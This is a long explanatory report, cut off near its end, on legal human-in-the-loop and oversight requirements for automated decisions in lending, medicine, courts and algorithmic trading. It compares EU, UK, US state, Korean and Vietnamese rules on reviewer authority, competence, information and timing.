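# Human-in-the-loop requirements for autonomous AI decisions in finance, medicine and the courts

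## What a human in the loop is and why laws require one

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must take part in, supervise or answer for a decision that a computer system makes or prepares. The decision may be whether a bank lends, whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, or whether a prisoner gets parole. Such rules are common. The scholar Ben Green has collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government alone, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop*. Two of the best-known rules are in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

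### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person has to prevent harm, to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the attack, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections help to train the model. These different roles explain some of the confusion about the phrase.

Most writers still distinguish three levels of human involvement, which were already in use in the weapons debate when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in 2012. With a human in the loop, a robot can select a target and fire only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch added that if supervision is limited enough, a weapon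 with a human on the loop is in effect one with the human out of the loop, a point that matters well beyond weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives almost the same three definitions for American defence policy.

Other writers define these positions differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would place "on" it, whether or not they are good at the job. They chose this definition because laws regularly install people who cannot do what lawmakers hoped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over" the loop for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A contract or statute that requires "a human in the loop" without further detail therefore leaves that person's role and required competence largely unspecified.

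### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, based on whether the decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and their contribution works as a gate. If the system produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop and holds a switch.

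Older scales of automation tend to blur the difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing a human to veto. A well-known scale from 2000 puts the two one level apart. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time, so the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

A switch can work at three times. The person may intervene during the decision, which Baum and Laux call synchronous. An intervention is synchronous if the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long the wait, so a bank that holds the day's decisions overnight for checking still qualifies. The person may instead review decisions afterwards (asynchronous), from logs or a weekly audit, and correct how the system behaves in future. Or the person may act in advance (anticipatory), by setting constraints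 that the system must obey. A typical constraint is a pre-set limit, which people choose for the size, rate or type of action and software enforces.

For this last kind, Baum and Laux require that somebody be able to inspect how the system behaves under the constraints and revise them. Otherwise, the constraints are just part of the design. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake. It works at machine speed, meaning that it decides too fast for a person to examine each decision before it takes effect. Nobody can correct the brake as it acts, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity still has influence over it.

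### One loan application, five arrangements

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan and the bank's software concludes that the bank should refuse. The table shows what happens to the application under each arrangement when the loan officer is asleep, when the post is vacant, and when the officer thinks the refusal is wrong but is overruled by a manager.

| Arrangement | Asleep | Absent | Overruled |
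|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: the officer must sign every decision | The application waits | It waits until the bank fills the post or drops the signature | The officer signs on instruction and the refusal goes out |
| Switch, during: the refusal goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it | The refusal goes out | The refusal goes out, as will every other | The officer stops it, the manager releases it |
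| Switch, afterwards: the officer audits refusals on Fridays | This refusal stands, and any fault in the software runs on | Nobody finds the fault | The officer reports the fault and the software stays as it was |
| Switch, in advance: the officer has set limits on what the software may do | The limits still hold | The limits hold but go out of date | The manager lifts a limit and the software acts beyond it |
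| Out of the loop | No difference | No difference | There is nobody to overrule |

If the officer at a gate falls asleep, applications pile up and customers complain. The delay is bad for an applicant who needs the money this week, but the bank can at least see that something is wrong. With a switch, the letters keep going out while the officer sleeps, and they look just like those sent when an attentive officer has read every file and found nothing to stop. Baum and Laux grant that watching without intervening doesn't change the individual output. They still count it as much of what good oversight consists in, because the overseer would have resisted a decision if it had been defective.

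The gate can also fail unnoticed. If an officer signs every application without reading it, or signs under orders, the applications keep moving. Each one still needs a signature, but the signature no longer reflects the officer's judgement.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on what counts as part of "the decision". If the software first discards a third of the applications and sends the rest to the officer, the officer is in the loop only for the applications that arrive. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which no longer has an operator. No human is in the loop if the lift's task is to move between floors, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor.

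### Why oversight asks for more than a position

A legal duty of human oversight concerns whether the person is prepared and able to intervene, as well as where they sit in the decision process. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a process and intervene where necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 GDPR suggests that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively", calls for a person who can step in and stop the system. The second arrangement may protect an applicant better if the officer approving decisions under the first only rubber-stamps them. Baum and Laux leave open how much risk reduction is "substantial"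 and admit that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Lawyers face a related problem with meaningful human involvement, the legal threshold below which a decision counts as fully automated even though a person was present.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). For the loan officer, these are a control that actually stops the letter, access to the information behind the score, the authority to disagree with it, and the intention of treating applicants fairly. The intention matters because an officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed may have the first three and never use them. The EDPS also denies that oversight can make up for a bad system. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making*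 (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should stay out of use until it is fixed.

A reviewer is the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. Even a well-equipped reviewer is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS reasons that if a reviewer accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Baum and Laux raise a further concern. Some people form their own view and then compare it with the machine's output, as a judge might with a risk score. Others come to adopt the system's way of judging cases, like a clinician who has used one warning tool for so long that they now judge which patients are in danger by its criteria. That clinician can still override the tool, meaning reject or change its output, but is a less independent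 check on it.

Overseers are also less independent when they take part in the process they oversee. For example, a bank may ask the loan officer who must sign every decision to watch the same process for faults. Baum and Laux accept that this overlap is sometimes unavoidable and suggest a separate overseer higher up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such layers in a hospital: a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches many reports for declining accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the model's retraining.

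### What the person is for

Lawmakers who require a person in the loop rarely say what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, and one person may hold several at once.

The most obvious purpose of having a human in the loop is to reduce errors. A person may catch a clear mistake, correct a bias that the system absorbed from its data, or notice that generally sound advice does not fit the case. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, while the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and may refuse them. Crootof and colleagues call these corrective roles. They also describe a resilience role, in which a person takes over or shuts the system down when it breaks.

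One reason to require a human is respect for the person being judged, which would apply even if the machine never erred. The argument is that a serious decision made by software alone treats someone as a bundle of data. In its strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect merely by being present. In its weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing the applicant's circumstances. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this dignity argument "neo-Luddite".

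A refused applicant may also want to contest the decision, and needs reasons to do so. Some systems cannot give reasons that a person would find satisfying. A human in a justificatory role can, but an employee who does not understand the system's score may invent a plausible explanation for it.

Another reason to require a human in the loop is so that someone answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold that person responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person without these is a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for something they could not affect. The person is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, when blaming them also shields the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

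The other roles are more modest. A person can be there to slow a process down, as when a regulator requires human approval of each trade in high-speed trading. Some people are kept in the loop to protect jobs, or to enter data and read out results. Others are stand-ins, there to show that something has been done about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins.

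These purposes require giving the human different powers. Suppose the bank has an employee phone every refused applicant, explain the main reasons and listen to the reply, but does not let that employee change the result. The applicant gets someone to talk to and an explanation, which may be enough to mount a challenge elsewhere. But the arrangement does not protect against error, because an employee who discovers on the phone that the software has confused two people with the same name cannot correct the mistake. A back-office checker with full power to correct the file would fix it, but the applicant would have nobody to talk to. A law that requires only "human involvement" allows either design.

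A slow, inconsistent person working with a fast, rigid system can combine the faults of both. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that the strengths of person and machine simply add up. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### Who stands behind the system

The loan officer is seldom the only one who may be responsible. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use under its own name is both. The distinction matters because providers and deployers control different things.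 In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for placing the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias mainly on providers, although the work setting also contributes to that bias.

AI agents further complicate human oversight. An agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, without approval of each action. Requiring approval at every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Baum and Laux expect that constraints set in advance may remain workable where agents act too quickly for anyone to react. A kill switch, which halts a system's activity at once, is the crudest form of control during operation, and somebody still has to notice in time that it is needed.

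Three further ideas apply after the event. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which system took an action, on whose authority and on what information. For the loan, that means a record of the software version, the data it used, the score and whatever the officer did. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain the decision and bear consequences for it. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) treats it as answerability to others, which requires, among other things, that somebody can ask the questions. Liability is the narrower idea of legal responsibility for harm, under which a court can, for example, order the bank to pay compensation.

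A perfect log may show exactly how the software reached a wrongful refusal and still leave the bank, the software company and the officer each blaming the others. The software cannot be sued, because it has no legal personality. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned in 2025 of "liability gaps". Its discussion paper, as quoted by Legal Cheek, describes these as cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm an AI system causes.

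## What general laws count as real human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by a machine alone, so it does not cover a loan refusal in which a bank's loan officer takes a real part. The AI Act requires human oversight of credit-scoring systems whether or not an officer signs each refusal. Colorado's new law gives refused applicants the chance of a human review afterwards. If human involvement is defined loosely, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign refusals without considering them, a credit-scoring system could be poorly supervised under the AI Act, and a Colorado applicant could be refused again by a reviewer who has not read the file.

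### From the 1995 directive to Article 22

The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 15 covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected someone, and that relied on data meant to evaluate personal characteristics such as creditworthiness, work performance or reliability. Each member state had to put this right into national law, and courts seldom applied it.

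Article 22 GDPR replaced the earlier rule in May 2018 and applies directly across the EU. It allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention after the decision, put their point of view and contest the outcome. Human involvement before the decision can keep the case out of Article 22 altogether.

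The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, warned in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Most later definitions build on these elements.

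### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A loan applicant whom a bank had refused asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank chose whether to lend.

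The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the applicant would have to seek one from a bank that did not know how the score was computed. They read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

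The ruling closes an easy way around Article 22, in which one company computes the score and another company's employee signs the decision. It leaves open how closely the employee may follow the score. An officer who refuses 95% of low-scoring applicants may be deferring to the software, or may have read every file and found that the software was usually right, and it is impossible to know which from the percentage alone.

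A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned what people can learn about automated decisions affecting them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. The company could instead explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. Such an explanation also helps a human reviewer, who has little basis for disagreeing with a low score without knowing the reasons for it.

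In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. A draft compromise among the member states' governments dropped the change in March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged negotiators not to reopen the matter. The draft was a negotiating text, and Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

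### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act attaches its oversight duty to the system. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, among them scoring individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges to research and apply the law. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

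- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. A loan officer might need to know that the model works poorly for self-employed applicants.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for a human decision.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a probability, a rank or a number with no meaning outside the product.
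- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These are all abilities, so the officer must be able to override a score, but nobody has to look at each score before the bank acts on it. Article 14(5) is stricter for the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate. For other uses, a human on the loop satisfies Article 14. The duty on automation bias is also modest, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

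Article 26 places the remaining duties on the deployer, here the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the provider. It must also keep logs and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The split between the two articles makes sense because only the bank can make sure that its officers may use the software company's override button without harming their careers.

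Under draft guidelines that the Commission issued for consultation in May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it cannot change the system's intended purpose (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox likewise concludes that oversight is a condition of complying with the high-risk rules, not a way to avoid them. The kind of human involvement can still help a provider show that a system only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may exempt it. But a system that profiles people, as a credit score does, can never use this exemption.

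An employee who cannot overturn the output therefore does not change the classification. The bank would also have an oversight problem, because Article 14 assumes the overseer can reverse the result.

None of these duties binds anyone yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so providers still had no agreed standard for effective oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock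 and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

### Britain's definition

UK law, unlike the EU's GDPR, defines a solely automated decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Anyone judging whether a human's part was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

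The new articles also relax the old rule, under which a lender needed a contract, a law or explicit consent before it could automate a refusal. Article 22B keeps strict conditions mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, the lender may usually automate the decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore settle through regulations much of what European courts have to decide case by case.

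The same Act sets a far lower threshold for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an official had that opportunity but never looked at the case, the decision would not count as entirely automated.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out the ordinary threshold for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says a person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer needs the ability, discretion and authority to change the decision, needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria should be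 met for every decision, so spot checks are insufficient because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

In the earlier example, the loan officer passes the test by reading each file before signing, but not by auditing refusals on Fridays, after they have gone out. If the letters go out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops them, the arrangement passes only if the officer has considered every file by then. Under the AI Act, the same arrangement could be adequate oversight even if the officer looked closely at only a few files.

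The ICO's examples distinguish meaningful human involvement in a similar way. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as late and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful. There is no meaningful involvement if a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit in real time and a human looks at it only when the customer complains. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds the examples of a hospital that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency and an insurer that sets premiums from drivers' social media posts. Both practices count as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved.

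The ICO's guidance treats some automatic results as human decisions. If a business has decided in advance which payment cards it accepts, software that rejects the others is only applying that decision. This is sensible for payment cards, but a lender could try to describe a fairly complicated set of cut-offs in the same way. The ICO last revised the guidance on 31 March 2026 and still labelled it a draft in June.

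### What American states ask for

American bills vary much more in their wording. Some forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, and others call for "oversight", "affirmative review" or a human who makes the "final" decision. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) groups the state and federal proposals by the worker's role.

The least demanding laws require only human review. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", and a 2025 Kentucky law requires review depending on the risk and the use. Some bills only require companies to report whether a human takes part. Others exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI once a person has reviewed the document. Khan points out that even a quick glance can therefore be enough to avoid disclosure.

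More demanding bills would give workers a right to reject or modify the model's output. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers do so when their professional judgement favours it. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of the bill also prohibited performance targets that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendations. A quota of files to close, for example, could discourage an officer from overriding the model even with full authority to do so.

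Other bills would require reviewers to gather evidence beyond the algorithm's output. California's SB 947 would require an employer's reviewer to independently corroborate an algorithmic recommendation and compile separate evidence about the worker. A Washington bill would require schools to investigate and consider context before they discipline a student based on a predictive score. These requirements make rubber-stamping harder because the reviewer has to produce something the software did not supply. Some laws reserve a task entirely for people. Texas, for example, has prohibited using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

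Khan's groups mix enacted laws with bills that may never pass, and most cover a single sector. Colorado and California have the broadest state rules, and both sets take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions on lending, insurance, healthcare, housing, jobs, education and essential government services. A consumer may request "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced, and the deployer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

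The statute defines that review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision and training to conduct the review. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the system's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind the result. This is the only law discussed here that requires reviewers to avoid automation bias, though it is unclear how anyone would prove a breach. The AI Act only requires awareness of that bias.

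The attorney general has to fill in the details by rule. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. The deployer would have to finish the review within 45 days, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible, and record who reviewed the case and why they reached their decision.

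One example in the draft is harder to reconcile with the statute. A shop's system refuses a customer a store card because of a low credit score. The reviewer upholds the refusal after confirming that the software worked as intended, without examining the underlying evidence. According to the draft, no further review is necessary. But checking that the software followed its rules cannot reveal whether a rule is wrong for this customer.

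Business groups object that the rules go too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about a revised draft of 6 October, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This account omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

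Crenshaw's other objection is stronger. The revised draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. This presumption also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion independently, a problem the SCHUFA ruling left open. The draft addresses it by letting the deployer rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Putting the burden on the deployer seems reasonable, since it controls the records, but a careful reviewer who keeps no notes may look the same as a careless one.

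Colorado's right has other limits. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the advocacy group EPIC criticises the law for exempting many industries that are likely to use such systems. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and consumers cannot sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

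Much like Article 22, California's privacy regulations use human involvement to decide which systems they cover. They apply to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not cover a system if a reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Otherwise, with some exceptions, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. A Californian bank whose loan officer meets these conditions may therefore have no obligations to an applicant under these rules, while in Colorado the same applicant could still ask for a review if an automated score had influenced the officer.

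### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea follows the European approaches in separate laws. Since March 2024, its Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse, or request an explanation of, fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, states as a general principle that people must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions. That principle is broader than anything in Article 14, but it gives a bank much less guidance on whom to appoint and what that person should know.

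### Green's case against oversight policies

More precise wording may not help if people cannot do what the law expects of them. Ben Green made that argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed officials' discretion to override, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green found that the policies lacked empirical support. Research showed people deferring to algorithms they should have doubted and overriding others in ways that made decisions worse. Explanations and training, on which the more ambitious policies relied, had not reliably solved the problem.

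Green's second criticism is that an oversight requirement can make a flawed system look acceptable, because the agency can answer each complaint by pointing to the official who oversees it. Responsibility then shifts from the people who chose the system to that official. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

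One reply, based on the human roles that Crootof and colleagues list, is that someone who listens to a refused applicant may be worth having even if accuracy stays the same. This is a fair defence of laws that aim at dignity or a hearing, but it does little to support Article 14 of the AI Act, whose stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and concludes that institutions should plan for it, for example by limiting terms of office and having more than one person decide. Khan points to collective agreements in which unions have negotiated review rules that suit particular workplaces, and observes that the bills have become more detailed over time.

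The newer laws go beyond requiring a human reviewer. Colorado's definition and the ICO's draft criteria both describe what the reviewer has to know and do. But none of the provisions described here requires a deployer to test whether its reviewers catch errors, and Green wanted evidence that they do before anyone relied on them.

### The elements of a baseline

Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic largely agree that a reviewer needs authority, competence and information. They differ on whether the reviewer must act before the decision takes effect. Hardly any mention how much time the reviewer needs. The "necessary support" in Article 26 of the AI Act could include time, but the article does not specify it. Colorado's proposed 45-day limit applies to how long the applicant waits, so a reviewer with hundreds of requests might still spend two minutes on each.

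| Element | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | California regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | In regulators' guidelines | Yes | In the ICO's draft guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | In regulators' guidelines | Yes, including training | In the ICO's draft guidance | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Must have training for the review |
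| Information | All relevant data, in regulators' guidelines | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Relevant data and factors, in the ICO's draft guidance | The output and other relevant information | Primary evidence, the system's limits and the principal factors |
| Enough time | No | Not named | No | No | No minimum; the August draft rules set a 45-day deadline |
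| Intervention before effect | Yes, if the decision is to escape the rule | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes, in the ICO's draft guidance | Yes, if the system is to escape the rules | No, the review follows an adverse outcome |

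## Rules for credit, trading and payments

A bank can hold a loan application until somebody has read it, but a firm whose software sends thousands of orders a second cannot have somebody read each order. The main trading rules in the US and the EU instead require people to set limits beforehand, watch the software while it trades and keep a means of stopping it. Payments by AI agents are harder to classify, because the customer approves a general instruction and the agent picks the purchases later.

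### What a refused borrower can demand

American federal law entitles a rejected credit applicant to reasons but not to a human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, its adverse-action notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

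The official commentary on Regulation B makes explaining credit refusals demanding for lenders with complicated models. They must disclose the factors that actually counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. An officer who merely followed the score may struggle to give reasons for the second stage.

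When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of disclosures. The applicant learns the score, the main factors that lowered it and the name of the credit agency, and can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the agency must then investigate. But federal law does not require the lender to have anyone reconsider the refusal, so an applicant with an accurate report but unusual circumstances has nowhere to appeal. Colorado's new review right will partly fill this gap.

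EU law goes further for consumer loans. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, applicants can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Someone refused a loan can therefore ask for a review even if an officer read the file and signed the refusal, a right that Article 22 GDPR does not provide. Applicants can also demand a clear explanation of the assessment and put their own point of view. When a lender refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Unlike Colorado's statute, it does not specify what the reviewer must know or examine.

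A British applicant has no right to human intervention under data protection law if an officer was meaningfully involved in refusing the application. The applicant can still complain to the lender and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free dispute service that considers cases individually.

### Limits on trading software

Brokers often let customers send orders to a stock exchange electronically under the broker's own identifier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned that some brokers did not control the risks of doing so (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). It proposed Rule 15c3-5 before the flash crash of May 2010 and adopted it six months after the crash. The rule requires brokers to put automatic checks between their customers and the market.

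The broker's software must check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if it would breach a pre-set credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The SEC also requires brokers to block orders for securities a customer is restricted from trading, to keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, and to send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

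Suppose a broker limits a hedge fund to $50 million of orders a day, and the fund has already placed $49.5 million. If the fund then places an order for $1 million, the software refuses it, and nobody at the broker has to review it. The broker's staff made the human decision when they set the limit, perhaps months earlier.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that another broker is better placed to make. The hedge fund therefore cannot loosen its own limit to trade faster, but it can ask the broker to do so, which brings a person back into the process. *Market Access Rule*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers, lists questions for firms to ask themselves about such requests, including how traders request a higher limit, what training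 they receive and whether software promptly reverses temporary increases. If nobody reverses an increase, the check keeps applying a limit that no longer offers much protection.

Once a year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. This certification covers the design and upkeep of the controls, not individual orders. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on compliance.

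In the EU, the detailed duties fall on the investment firm that runs the trading algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. Like the American rule, it requires checks on orders before they reach a trading venue. It also requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk control function to monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the triggering event. The firm must have enough staff who understand its systems and strategies, and it must train them.

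The European Commission also requires the firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue to which it is connected. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says a single decision by the firm should be enough to do this, although the firm may need gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. This requirement has applied since 2018 and provides fairly complete traceability.

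RTS 6 does require human approval at certain points, all of them outside the ordinary flow of orders:

- A person designated by senior management must authorise a new algorithm, or a substantial update, before the firm uses it.
- After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- If the firm wants to send an order that its own limits have blocked, the risk function must check it and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may do this only exceptionally, for a specific trade.

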